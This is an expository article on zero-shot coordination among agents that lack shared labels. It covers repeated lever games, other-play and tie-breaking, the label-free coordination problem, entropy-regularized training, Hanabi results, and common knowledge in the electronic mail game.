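Players who repeat the game and see each other's pulls can coordinate without shared names. After they pull different levers, they can distinguish the lever Ann pulled, the lever Bob pulled, and the untouched rest. Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, worked out how players with identical preferences should use such distinctions.

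They restrict players to "attainable" strategies. A player must treat levers the same way until something distinguishes them, and players in indistinguishable positions must use the same strategy. An optimal strategy is the attainable one that gives both players the highest payoff.

With two levers, the players match in the first round with probability ½. After a miss, each can repeat its pull or switch. If both repeat or both switch, they miss again, so they match only when exactly one switches. If each repeats with probability q, this happens with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most ½, reached at q = ½. With that choice, every round has a ½ chance of a match, and the first match comes in round 2 on average. Goranko and colleagues compare this to two people on a pavement who keep stepping the same way as they try to pass each other.

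A third lever makes coordination faster. The players match in the first round with probability only 1/3, but a miss leaves exactly one untouched lever. Both can single it out, so they meet there in round 2. The average is

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3 ≈ 1.67

With ten levers, a miss leaves eight untouched, and picking from those gives a match only one time in eight. The players do better to use the two levers they have already pulled. Each repeats its own pull or moves to the other's lever with equal probability, which gives a match half the time and so takes two more rounds on average. The first match comes on average in round

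1 + 9/10 × 2 = 2.8

With n levers, this rule takes 3 − 2/n rounds on average, which is always less than 3. If both players instead pick at random among all ten levers until they match, they need ten rounds on average.

The figures for two and three levers follow from Haller and Crawford's own rules, as Goyal and Janssen report them. For ten levers, it remains to show that no other rule is faster. Players might accept a lower chance of matching now if the next miss would create a more useful distinction. With an even number of levers, this never pays:

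1. After a miss, swapping the two players also swaps the levers they pulled. An even number of levers is left, so these can be paired off too. Every lever j then has a mirror image j′, and if Ann pulls j with probability pⱼ, Bob pulls j′ with the same probability.
2. The players match with probability M = Σⱼ pⱼpⱼ′. With probability S = Σⱼ pⱼ², Bob pulls the mirror image of Ann's lever, which is a miss that leaves their positions indistinguishable.
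3. M is at most S, because 2pⱼpⱼ′ ≤ pⱼ² + pⱼ′².
4. Let V be the lowest possible average number of further rounds. A match takes one round, a mirrored miss leads to an average of at least 1 + V, and any other miss leads to at least 2. So V ≥ M + S(1 + V) + 2(1 − M − S), which simplifies to V ≥ 2 − M + S(V − 1).
5. Since M ≤ S, this gives V ≥ 2 + S(V − 2). S is below 1 for any policy that can produce a match, so V is at least 2.

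Haller and Crawford's players try to maximize their total payoff, possibly discounting later rounds, rather than to match as early as possible. With two, three or ten levers, the same rules achieve both goals.

| Levers | Chance of a match in round 1 | Average round of the first match | The same, with a leader and a follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
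| 4 | 0.25 | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 2.33 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2.80 | 1.90 |

Five levers take less time than four because a miss leaves three untouched levers, which the players can treat as a new three-lever game. If the number of levers, n, is odd, players who always pull an untouched lever are certain to match by round (n + 1)/2, when only one is left. *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (2021) proves that no rule guarantees a match when n is even. It also proves that games of this kind take longer on average than any other two-player game of the same size in which the players either win or lose together, except when there are three levers.

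A third player can create distinctions too. In an example from Goranko and colleagues, three people try to meet at one of two places, having agreed on a rule but not on a place. After the first round, at least two of them are together. If the third is alone, that person moves to the other place, so all three meet by round 2.

The three-lever rule is the only optimal strategy in its game, so each player can work it out alone. With two or ten levers, several strategies are optimal, partly because players who have matched can keep matching either by repeating their pulls or by switching together. Both players have to make the same choice between repeating and switching.

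People do not always find the optimal rule, even when it is unique. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* tested players on very simple games repeated twice, presented so that the players had no common description of them in the first round. The experimenters found evidence of optimal learning when they limited both the information available and the mental effort required. Irrelevant information and more complex tasks hindered it.

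### When the options are not quite identical

Real options are never identical. One lever has a scratch, another is nearer the door, and no two have exactly the same payoff. But a difference helps players coordinate only if both notice it and rank the options alike, so the 1/n result can still apply.

Suppose one of ten levers has a scratch, and each player independently notices it with probability s. A player who notices it pulls that lever, and a player who doesn't picks at random. They match with probability

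s² + (1 − s²)/10 = 0.1 + 0.9s²

If each player has a 50% chance of noticing the scratch, they match about a third of the time. If each has a 90% chance, they still fail to match in about one round in six.

Even players who notice every mark need a common way to rank them. If one lever has a scratch and another has rust, and neither mark seems the more natural choice, the players can only pick between the two at random, and they match half the time. If all ten levers have different marks and the players have no common ranking, the chance of a match is 1/10 again. A single scratched lever among nine plain ones is much easier to agree on.

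Small differences in payoff have a similar weakness. If both players know the exact payoffs, they can both pull the best lever. But if their estimates have independent errors much larger than the real differences, every lever is about equally likely to look best to either player, and they match about one time in ten.

Agents can also fail to coordinate when their options are easy to tell apart. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) gives the example of a team that greets with a handshake and another that uses a fist bump. Both teams can score equally well on their own but fail when their members meet. The training method other-play normally uses only symmetries that leave the whole problem unchanged. The paper also treats options as interchangeable if swapping them preserves the expected return of optimal policies, and it reports that this improved coordination between independently trained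 agents more than exact symmetries did. An objection based on tiny physical differences therefore misses many practical cases, in which agents can distinguish the options but have no common reason to prefer one.

### Different descriptions and partial languages

Players need some shared way of describing even the distinctions they create through play. To follow the rule "repeat your last pull", for example, they must agree on what counts as the same action, even though the rule doesn't name any option.

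Goyal and Janssen show this by adapting an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Ann describes a two-option game with the words TOP and BOTTOM. Bob's words are TOTTOM, which means the top option up to round t and the bottom one afterwards, and BOP, which means the reverse. Suppose they match on the top option in round t and both decide to stick with what worked. In the next round, Ann's TOP still means the top option, but Bob's TOTTOM now means the bottom one, so they fail to match, and each can accuse the other of changing. Knowing both languages would not solve the problem, because they would still have to choose the same one to act on.

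Bob's words look contrived, but in his language TOP is the word that changes meaning after round t. The example is weak as a prediction about people, since hardly anyone thinks in such terms. It is more useful for showing what the repeated-play results assume. Even the three-lever rule requires both players to keep the same idea of "the untouched lever" from one round to the next. Goyal and Janssen point out that without a common language, the rule no longer guarantees a match in round 2.

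Players can still coordinate with much less than a name for every lever. *Coordination and learning with a partial language* (Blume, 1998) shows that they can use commonly known structure even if they start without a common language. Suppose eleven identical levers are evenly spaced in a circle. None stands out at first, so the chance of a match in the first round is 1/11. But after any miss, exactly one lever is equally far from the two that the players pulled. Both can pull it in round 2, even if they have no shared starting point and disagree about which direction is clockwise. The first match then comes in round 1.91 on average, compared with 2.82 if they choose randomly between the two levers they have already pulled.

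Some structures also help in the first round. If eleven levers stand in a row and the players face each other across it, Ann's left is Bob's right, but both can find the middle lever. With ten levers there is no middle one. The players could each pick one of the two end levers at random and match half the time, but the two central levers would work equally well, and the players would have to settle on the same pair.

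## The label-free coordination problem and what it leaves open

Designers who build agents separately can lack shared names for the levers, just as Ann and Bob do. Hu and colleagues described this situation informally and argued that the designers should all use other-play. Treutlein and colleagues defined it exactly, as the label-free coordination (LFC) problem, and proved that other-play can fall short of the best solution. They also argued that even the best solution is not what zero-shot coordination needs.

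### One problem under two sets of labels

An isomorphism between two Dec-POMDPs, D and E, is a translation from one to the other. It pairs each agent, state, action and observation of D with exactly one in E and preserves how the problem works. Writing f(x) for the translation of x, this means that

- P_E(f(s′) | f(s), f(a)) = P_D(s′ | s, a)
- Z_E(f(o) | f(s), f(a)) = Z_D(o | s, a)
- R_E(f(s), f(a)) = R_D(s, a)

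The starting states must also have the same probabilities, and both problems must last equally long.

Suppose two players each have levers numbered 1 and 2, and they score 1 if they pull levers with the same number and −1 if they don't. If someone swaps the numbers on the second player's levers, the players now score 1 when their lever numbers differ. The game is the same, but the plan "both pull lever 1" has to be restated as "the first player pulls lever 1 and the second pulls lever 2".

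The general rule for carrying a joint policy π from D to E is

(f*π)ⱼ(a | h) = πᵢ(f⁻¹(a) | f⁻¹(h)), where i = f⁻¹(j)

Agent j in E translates its history h back into D's labels, finds what its counterpart i would do given that history, and translates that action into E's labels. The translated policy has the same expected return in E as the original has in D.

### A game between designers

The LFC game for a problem D has one designer for each agent. A designer's strategy is a learning algorithm σ, which takes any relabelled version of D and returns a joint policy, possibly at random. The game has four steps:

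1. Each designer receives a copy of D with its agents, states, actions and observations numbered at random.
2. Each designer runs their algorithm on their own copy.
3. A random isomorphism translates each resulting joint policy back into D.
4. Agent 1 follows its part of the first designer's policy, agent 2 its part of the second designer's, and so on. Their expected return is every designer's payoff.

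If π⁽ⁱ⁾ is designer i's translated joint policy, the payoff is

U(σ₁, …, σ_N) = E[ J(π₁⁽¹⁾, …, π_N⁽ᴺ⁾) ]

The translation in step 3 is random because a problem with identical parts has several correct translations. Nine identical levers can be matched to nine others in 362,880 ways, and the designers cannot tell which way the other side is using.

The LFC problem is to find one learning algorithm to recommend to all the designers:

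max_σ U(σ, …, σ)

If the algorithm has to work for a whole set of problems, the objective is its average payoff over the set.

### The other-play objective

A symmetry is an isomorphism from a problem to itself. Other-play scores a joint policy by relabelling each agent's part with its own randomly chosen symmetry:

J_OP(π) = E[ J( (g₁*π)₁, …, (g_N*π)_N ) ]

where g₁, …, g_N are independent draws, with every symmetry equally likely. In the lever game with one 0.9 lever, the symmetries shuffle the nine levers that pay 1. "Both pull lever 3" therefore has an other-play value of 1/9, while "both pull the 0.9 lever" keeps its full value of 0.9.

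Hu and colleagues implemented this by giving each agent a differently relabelled version of the environment in every training episode, using symmetries supplied in advance. Their original version did not relabel the players. Treutlein and colleagues added player relabelling because designers may not know which of two interchangeable players their agent will be. If a policy has player 1 stay and player 2 move, and two designers each assume their agent is player 1, both agents will stay.

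The original argument for other-play was that designers without labels must produce every relabelled version of a policy equally often. Two designers who start from the same policy then earn its other-play value on average, so they should choose the policy with the highest such value. But this assumes that only one policy, apart from its relabelled versions, has the highest value.

### Two ways to continue after a match

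Treutlein and colleagues disprove this assumption with the two-stage lever game. Two interchangeable players each pull one of two identical levers, see what the other did, and then pull again. In each round, they score 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 otherwise.

In the first round, the players can only pick at random, so they match half the time. After a miss, they again do best to choose at random, because neither has a distinct role. After a match, they can be sure of another one if both repeat their pull or if both switch to the other lever. If they use the same rule, their expected total is

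½ (1 + 1) + ½ (−1 + 0) = 0.5

If one repeats and the other switches, every match leads to a miss:

½ (1 − 1) + ½ (−1 + 0) = −0.5

Both rules, "repeat" and "switch", are optimal under other-play. Each symmetry relabels the whole episode at once, so a player who repeats still repeats after relabelling. Other-play therefore pairs each rule only with itself. An algorithm that learns each rule half the time maximizes the other-play objective in every run. In the LFC game, however, it averages ½ × 0.5 + ½ × (−0.5) = 0, while an algorithm that always learned the same rule would average 0.5.

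Hu and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with basic other-play, and the agents scored about 8 points less in cross-play than with their training partners. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties of this kind, rather than imperfect training, may be the cause, but they did not test this.

### Breaking the tie

They repair other-play with a tie-breaking function, which ranks equally good policies so that all designers choose the same one. The function must produce a unique winner and pick equivalent policies however the problem is labelled. For example, it could prefer policies whose successive actions are more alike, which favours "repeat".

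Other-play with tie-breaking is an optimal solution to the LFC problem, and its payoff equals the highest other-play value. No algorithm can achieve a higher payoff, because a designer who picks among policies at random could get the same results from a single policy that makes the random choices during play. The random labels then spread this policy evenly over its symmetric versions, so the designers' payoff is its other-play value.

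The designers are also in a Nash equilibrium when they all use this algorithm. If one of two interchangeable designers could gain by changing algorithm alone, then both could gain by each making that change with a small probability, since they would rarely both change at once. But this is impossible if the algorithm was already the best one for both to use.

If all the designers instead broke ties in favour of "switch", they would reach another equilibrium with the same payoff. The LFC problem doesn't address how they would choose between these equilibria, because it assumes that someone recommends one algorithm to everybody.

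For problems where nobody has worked out a ranking by hand, Treutlein and colleagues use a neural network with random weights:

1. Train K policies with other-play, starting from different random seeds.
2. Record many episodes of each policy, with each agent's part relabelled at random.
3. Rewrite each record without its labels. The first action becomes 0, the next new action becomes 1, and a repeated action keeps its number.
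4. Use the network to turn each record into a number, and average these over the episodes and over both ways of ordering the players.
5. Keep the policy with the highest average.

Pulling left twice and pulling right twice both become "0, 0", while pulling left and then right becomes "0, 1". The record no longer depends on the labels but still distinguishes repeating from switching. The network works like a hash function, which gives each item an arbitrary but reproducible number. The designers must use the same network with the same weights to agree.

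Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 policies for the two-stage lever game and divided them into ten groups of 32, with each group representing one designer. With one policy per designer, which is ordinary other-play, the average cross-play score was −0.03. It rose to 0.14 when each designer chose between two policies, 0.48 with four and 0.50 with eight or more. Designers need several policies because they can choose the one the network ranks highest only if training has produced it. With two policies each, a designer lacks that policy about a quarter of the time. Two designers then agree with probability (¾)² + (¼)² = 0.625 and should average 0.125, close to the measured 0.14.

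The authors repeated the test with twenty sets of random weights, and only four favoured "repeat", the rule they consider more reasonable. Designers who used any of the other sixteen would coordinate just as well with one another, but probably not with a newcomer who expected a successful choice to be repeated.

They also mention choosing the policy that training produces most often. This would be unreliable here because 163 of the 320 runs learned one rule and 157 learned the other, so another 320 runs could easily reverse the order.

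### When the highest score needs an arbitrary choice

In a second example, the asymmetric lever game, the players have three rounds and three levers each. In the first two rounds, they score 1 if both pull lever 1 or both pull lever 2, and −1 otherwise. In the third, they score 1 if player 1 pulls lever 3, whatever player 2 does. This extra task is easy, but it lets both designers tell the players apart.

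The players can now guarantee a match in the second round even after a miss, because one can stay on its lever while the other moves to join it. The first round averages 0 and the other two are worth 1 each, so the highest possible average total is 2. Four kinds of policy achieve it, since either player can move after a miss, and the players can repeat or switch after a match. Training produced all four. Ordinary other-play averaged 0.90 in cross-play, and tie-breaking among 32 policies raised this to 1.97.

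Treutlein and colleagues consider none of these policies sensible for strangers, because the extra task gives no reason why one player rather than the other should move. They would prefer both players to choose at random after a miss. But that policy earns only 1.5, so no optimal solution to the LFC problem can produce it. Tie-breaking doesn't help, because it chooses only among policies with the highest other-play value.

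The alternatives can be compared by assuming that both players repeat after a match:

| What the players do after a miss | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Both designers chose the same player to move | 2 |
| The designers chose different players to move | 1 |
| At least one player chooses at random | 1.5 |

If the designers agree with probability p, choosing who moves earns 1 + p on average. If each designer chooses player 1 with probability x, then p = x² + (1 − x)², which is never below ½, so choosing at random during play never has a higher average. The advantage of choosing at random is that no pair of agents will fail after every miss. The example supports the objection to arbitrary conventions, but it does not show that avoiding them raises the average score.

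### Sharing ideas but not code

Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the LFC problem does not capture the aim of zero-shot coordination. Withholding the labels was meant to stop designers from relying on arbitrary conventions, but an optimal algorithm can still use a shared random network as one. They accept that relying on such a convention may be reasonable in practice when a central authority can recommend a tie-breaking function to everyone, or when designers already share a natural bias, such as a preference for simple policies.

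In the revised problem, designers may share only high-level ideas, not random seeds, parameters or code. Each designer then writes their own implementation and trains an agent on a randomly chosen environment. Unlike the LFC problem, this one has no formal definition, because the line between ideas and implementation details is vague.

Requiring designers to express the idea in words would not exclude arbitrary choices. "After a match, always switch" contains no code, parameters or seeds, but it is just as arbitrary as a random network that favours switching. Requiring the idea to be general would not exclude that network either, since it can rank policies for any Dec-POMDP. Unless the idea is precise enough to determine the program, designers may also break ties differently. The revised problem is really meant to exclude arbitrary choices, and it relies on the judgement that repeating a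 success is natural and abandoning it is not.

### Looking for the right symmetries

If "repeat" and "switch" counted as versions of the same policy, there would be no tie to break. They do count as the same when Treutlein and colleagues apply Harsanyi and Selten's method for selecting equilibria to the lever game, because the method treats each decision point as a separate agent, so its symmetries can shuffle the levers differently in each round.

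This leaves the players with too little to coordinate on. Suppose the two-round game has ten levers. After a match, the players can't all switch to the same new lever, because the other nine are indistinguishable, so "repeat" is the only good rule. The best policy under other-play has an expected total of −0.7:

- The first round is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8.
- After a match, repeating it earns 1.
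- After a miss, each player picks one of the two levers already pulled. They match half the time, for an average of 0.
- The second round is therefore worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

With the Harsanyi–Selten symmetries, the players have to ignore what happened in the first round and pick at random again, for a total of −1.6.

With a third round, even other-play faces a tie again. Suppose one player pulls lever 3 and the other lever 7 in the first round, and both pull lever 7 in the second. In the third, they can both pull lever 7 again or both switch to lever 3. Treutlein and colleagues ask whether some intermediate notion of symmetry would remove the need for tie-breaks while still allowing as much coordination as possible.

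*Expected Return Symmetries* sets out two criteria for choosing which relabellings to allow. The relabelled versions of a policy should be varied enough to represent the partners an agent might meet, and they should all be good policies, since a sensible partner would not use a bad one. If the only allowed relabelling changes nothing, other-play becomes self-play. If every possible exchange of policies counts as a relabelling, the agent prepares for a partner who acts at random.

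The paper's own relabellings only have to keep optimal policies optimal, so they can change the details of the problem. For example, one pair of matching actions might pay 1 point immediately and another might pay 1 point a round later. Swapping the two pairs changes when the reward arrives, so the swap is not a symmetry of the problem, but it leaves the total return unchanged.

Even this broader set does not remove the tie in the two-stage lever game, because its relabellings also apply to the whole episode and so cannot turn a player who repeats into one who switches. The paper acknowledges that agents can still learn optimal policies that are not relabelled versions of each other and may be incompatible. It also notes that the two criteria are not sufficient. Designers could satisfy both by choosing relabellings that leave one favourite policy unchanged, but this would amount to agreeing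 on the policy itself.

### Training that leads to one policy

Another approach is to make every training run end at the same policy. Training methods often include a bonus for unpredictable actions, called entropy regularization, to keep agents exploring. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) proves that a large enough bonus makes training converge to the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy treats symmetric options alike. The proof applies to idealized training that follows the exact gradient and stores the policy as a table. Forkel and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim about the noisy steps of real training after finding a mistake in its proof, but they still think the claim is true.

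In two-player Hanabi, raising the weight on the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score stayed close to 24.5. With three players, the average cross-play score rose from 3.57 to 24.28. After training, the agents always took their most probable action, which removed the randomness that the bonus had encouraged. Agents trained with different weights also played well together if the weights were high and close to each other, so designers might not need to agree on an exact weight.

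These scores show that agents can come close to a perfect result in Hanabi without agreeing on a tie-breaking function, at least when one team trains them with similar code. They do not show that the method finds a good policy in every game. In the two-stage lever game, both levers are worth the same with a partner who picks at random, so picking at random in both rounds is a resting point for training, whatever the size of the bonus. A large enough bonus leaves no other resting point, so training must end there. This removes the tie, but the players earn 0 instead of 0.5.

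Forkel and colleagues give a similar example based on the cat-and-dog game. When showing Bob the animal lowers the score by 8 points, the best policy without an arbitrary signal is for Alice to show it, which scores 2. If the bonus is large enough to rule out arbitrary signals, Bob acts too randomly during training for Alice to rely on his guess, so she learns to end the game for 1 point. In Yokai, self-play and cross-play scores became equal only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

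### Work on the revised problem

Wolski and colleagues tested part of the revised problem by pairing agents from different implementations of other-play that differed in features such as network type, learning-rate schedule and discount factor. These pairs did about as well as pairs from a single implementation, but the comparison can't rule out ties like the one in the two-stage lever game. If each run chose "repeat" or "switch" at random, agents would clash just as often within an implementation as between implementations. They also found that cross-play scores tended to fall into several clusters, which could result from incompatible solutions or from a few badly trained agents.

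*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) argues that removing arbitrary conventions does not by itself give agents anything to coordinate on. It adds a signal from the episode, based on what both agents are attending to, which can help even when the problem has no symmetries. The agents' designers would still have to agree to use this signal, but that is more like sharing an idea than sharing a random seed.

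Designers of language-model agents can share an idea as text. Hayler and colleagues propose a "coordination-friendly definition", a short set of general principles that all developers would include in their agents' prompts. In their hand-written version, agents should avoid signals that an equivalent signal could replace and roles that the players could swap. In the cat-and-dog game, this text led different models to remove the wall consistently and take the certain 5 points. When models chose each action from a prompt and played with copies of themselves, it reduced coordination failures in six of nine small games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It helped much less when the models wrote a program to play the whole game.

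The text also made agents too cautious. They kept choosing the safe option in games where they could have formed a convention during play. The two-stage lever game shows why this is difficult to avoid. "Repeat after a match" could be replaced by "switch after a match", so a literal reading of the principle rules out both, although the players need one of them to earn 0.5. The text does include an instruction to judge whether a convention is arbitrary or essential, but the revised problem leaves that distinction undefined.

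Hayler and colleagues also used a language model to improve the principles automatically. The resulting text was about two-thirds shorter and contained an instruction to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. It worked better than the hand-written text for Grok 4.1 Fast when the model chose each action from a prompt, and it gave modest gains when different models wrote programs that played together. But a prompt works partly like code for a language model, so developers who share its exact wording share more than an idea. A stricter test of the revised problem would have each developer express the principle in their own words.

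## What the partners must already have in common

Every positive result so far depends on something that the partners share before they meet.

| Result | What the partners must already share |
|---|---|
| Players match unnamed levers within three rounds on average | An idea of what counts as the same lever, and a rule for using earlier pulls |
| Other-play with tie-breaking is optimal without labels | The algorithm, a standard form for writing down the task, and the tie-breaking function |
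| Bayesian players converge to an equilibrium | Priors that include each other's real strategies |
| Players with a reflective oracle can have such priors | The same oracle |
| Members of a socially intelligent group cooperate | The group's convention |

Small differences in what the partners assume can greatly reduce their payoff. Suppose Ann knows that nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9, but Bob thinks that all ten pay 1. Ann pulls the tenth lever because she expects Bob to single it out too. Bob picks at random, so they match only a tenth of the time and earn 0.09 on average instead of 0.9.

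The partners' lists of symmetries also matter. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* reports that other-play averaged 116.8 in cross-play on OvercookedV2, a cooking benchmark, when each agent's view was centred on itself. In an earlier test that placed the view on a fixed grid, the reported score was 47. The two scores are not directly comparable, but the paper found that agents with the fixed grid developed conventions about positions, which the list of symmetries did not cover because it only swapped ingredients.

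Each partner also has to believe that the other shares its approach. Hu and colleagues show that neither side wants to abandon other-play if the other is using it. But this result doesn't give designers a reason to use other-play if they doubt that the other side will.

### Agreeing on how to agree

Designers who can't agree on actions can try to agree on a rule for choosing them. But several rules usually work equally well, so the designers have to agree on which one to use. They could use a second rule to choose the first, but they would have to agree on that one too.

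In the two-stage lever game, for example, a tie-breaking function chooses between "repeat" and "switch" after a match. For every function that prefers "repeat", another prefers "switch" and works just as well. Designers with no reason to prefer either function agree half the time, which is no better than if each had tossed a coin.

Moving up a level does help if the designers' choices there are biased in the same direction. Suppose 80 per cent of random networks would break ties in favour of "switch", and two designers each draw their own network. The networks agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the designers average 0.68 × 0.5 − 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.18, compared with 0 for tossing coins. If each designer took a majority vote among a hundred networks, both would almost always get "switch" and they would average close to 0.5. They would then need to share the network design, the input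 format and the idea of voting, but no random weights.

The regress can end at a level where only one option is best, because the partners need to have the same rule but need not have agreed on it. With three identical levers, for example, the only optimal strategy after a miss is for both players to move to the untouched lever. Both must still be looking for the best pair of strategies, but this is much less to share than a numbering of the levers.

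It can also stop at something outside the players' reasoning, such as a common culture or an authority that recommends a rule. But then the partners coordinate because of their shared past, and zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without one.

### Mutual and common knowledge

Partners who have the same rule may still fail to use it if they don't know they share it. Suppose Ann and Bob each get a private letter advising them to pull lever 3. If neither knows about the other's letter, neither has much reason to follow the advice.

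A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it. E¹(p) means "both players know p", and Eᵏ⁺¹(p) means "both players know Eᵏ(p)". The fact p is mutual knowledge of order k if E¹(p), …, Eᵏ(p) are all true, and it is common knowledge if Eᵏ(p) is true for every k. An announcement to both players in the same room creates common knowledge at once, while private messages tend to add one order at a time.

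### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that even a very high order of mutual knowledge can have quite different effects from common knowledge. With numbers filled in, his game works as follows:

- In state a, which has probability 0.6, each player earns 10 if both choose A.
- In state b, which has probability 0.4, each player earns 10 if both choose B.
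- A player who chooses B alone loses 20, while the other gets 0.
- Both get 0 if they match on the wrong action for the state.

Only Ann learns the state. In state b, her computer automatically sends a message to Bob's. Bob's computer confirms it, Ann's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive. Each message is lost with probability 0.1. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent, then chooses an action.

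In state a, B never earns Ann more than A does, so suppose she chooses A there. The rest follows step by step:

1. If Bob has received nothing, the probability of state a is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.94. Ann chooses A in that state, so Bob should choose A too.
2. If Ann has sent one message and received no reply, either her message failed (probability 0.1) or Bob's reply did (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that Bob received nothing is therefore 0.1 / 0.19 ≈ 0.53, and in that case he chooses A. By choosing B, Ann earns at most 0.47 × 10 − 0.53 × 20 ≈ −5.8. By choosing A, she gets 0.
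3. If Bob has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, it is again slightly more likely that his own message failed than that the next one did. The calculation is the same, so he chooses A.

The argument repeats for any number of messages, so the players never choose B. More reliable messages don't help. If only one in a thousand fails, the computers exchange a thousand on average, but the last message sent is still slightly more likely to have failed than its reply. *Faulty Communication* finds that the result also holds when the messages are timed more realistically and in some versions with more than two players.

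The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved in 1990 that if a channel does not guarantee delivery, exchanging messages over it cannot create common knowledge that the players would not have had without the messages. They applied this to two generals who must attack together or not at all and can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. Suppose a plan has them attack after some number of messages have arrived. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so the sender would attack even if it had not. The other general would then have to attack without it too, so the plan didn't need that message. Removing the messages one at a time leaves a plan to attack without any communication. If the generals would not attack without communicating, they can never attack.

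### When the players share the loss

A survey, *Common Knowledge and Interactive Behaviors* (2000), uses the electronic mail game to argue that common knowledge is essential for solving coordination problems.

But these players do not share their payoffs, because when they choose differently, only the one who chose B loses anything. The argument fails if both lose 20 in that case.

Suppose Ann then chooses B whenever the state is b, and Bob chooses B whenever he has received a message. In state b they average 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, compared with 0 if they always choose A. Neither gains by deviating. If Ann gets no reply, for example, B earns her about −5.8 as before, but A now earns 0.47 × (−20) ≈ −9.5, because Bob may have received her message and chosen B.

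In any game where players share payoffs, the joint policy with the highest expected payoff is an equilibrium, because a deviation that helped one player would help both, and the payoff is already as high as it can be. Partners can therefore coordinate well without common knowledge of the state, as long as they can tolerate an occasional failure. But always choosing A is also an equilibrium, so strangers have to expect the same equilibrium.

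Changing how the players get the news can also help when they do not share the loss. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way. In Rubinstein's game with the numbers above, suppose the mediator writes to each player separately in state b, and each message fails with probability 0.1. If one player gets the message, the other has it with probability 0.9, so choosing B earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 if the other also chooses B on receiving the message. Choosing B on receiving the message works as long as fewer than a third of messages fail.

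### Knowing each other's beliefs

Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed in 1995 that equilibrium between two players doesn't require common knowledge. If each player knows the other's payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects them to do, then their beliefs about each other's actions form a Nash equilibrium. With three or more players, the theorem needs stronger conditions, including common knowledge of the beliefs and a common prior.

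In the proof for two players, Ann knows that Bob is rational, and she knows his payoffs and his beliefs about her. So if she thinks he might pull lever 3, she must think it is a best response to those beliefs. The same reasoning applies to Bob's beliefs about Ann. Each player therefore expects the other to choose only best responses, which is what an equilibrium requires.

Strangers do not know each other's beliefs, and the theorem doesn't show how they could learn them. If Ann is sure that Bob will pull lever 3 and Bob is sure that Ann will pull lever 7, both can be rational and still fail to match. Even knowing each other's beliefs may not help much. If both players think that the other is equally likely to pull any of ten identical levers, and both know this, the theorem's conditions hold and they match one time in ten.

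### Which differences the players recognize

What strangers can reasonably believe about each other depends on which options they can tell apart. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, study this by imagining that each player asks a different consultant for advice on an unfamiliar game. The consultants' advice has to meet three conditions:

- It is a Nash equilibrium.
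- It gives symmetric options the same probability.
- It gives symmetric players the same advice.

In one example, four people sit around a table with four identical objects, and each gets $12 if they all choose the same one. The consultants can only advise them to choose at random, which gives them a (1/4)³ = 1/64 chance of all choosing the same object.

Suppose there are two players and one object pays $x instead of $12. Three recommendations now meet the conditions: choose that object, choose at random among the other three, or mix all four so that the other player is indifferent. To pick one, the consultants need a principle that is not specific to the game, which Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics call a meta-norm. If the meta-norm is to choose whatever is best for both players, they recommend the $x object when x is above 4, because choosing at random among the other three earns $12/3 = $4 on average.

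Visible features, which the paper calls a frame, can distinguish options that have the same payoff. If one of four objects has a different shape, both players can single it out even if both shapes are new to them. If two objects have one shape and two have another, the players need a familiar ranking of the shapes, which raises their chance of matching from a quarter to a half.

More detail does not remove the need for a meta-norm. Suppose two of the four objects have the same unfamiliar label and the other two each have a label of their own. One meta-norm is to choose an object whose label appears once, and another is to choose one whose label appears twice. Two players match half the time if they follow the same meta-norm and never if they follow different ones. In general, the more differences players recognize, the more recommendations meet the conditions. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics therefore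 assume common knowledge of a meta-norm, so their theory shows where the regress has to stop but not why players would stop at the same place.

### Learning the symmetries separately

Other-play normally needs a list of the task's symmetries. In the method from *Expected Return Symmetries*, each designer instead trains several self-play policies, searches for relabellings that keep their scores high, and uses the best ones in other-play. In a two-round game with three levers, five agents searched separately and all found the same six relabellings, which are the game's exact symmetries.

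In Hanabi, agents trained this way averaged 21.64 in cross-play, compared with 8.61 for agents trained by other-play with all 120 exact symmetries and 4.02 for ordinary self-play agents. The result in OvercookedV2 was much less impressive. The average cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28, so the gap between the two narrowed mainly because the agents did worse with their own training partners.

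The designers no longer have to share a list, but they must share the learning rule and find similar relabellings. According to the paper, success depends heavily on the policies from which the relabellings are learned.

### Training without any symmetries

High-entropy training does not use symmetries. In Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues found that it helped even more in larger teams than in pairs. With four players, raising the weight on the entropy bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 0.31 to 24.10. With five, a weight of 0.08 increased it from 0.32 to 21.27.

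The designers must still use the same kind of training and a similar, sufficiently large weight. How large the weight must be depends partly on the network, since agents that remembered only their latest observation needed much higher weights than agents with a longer memory.

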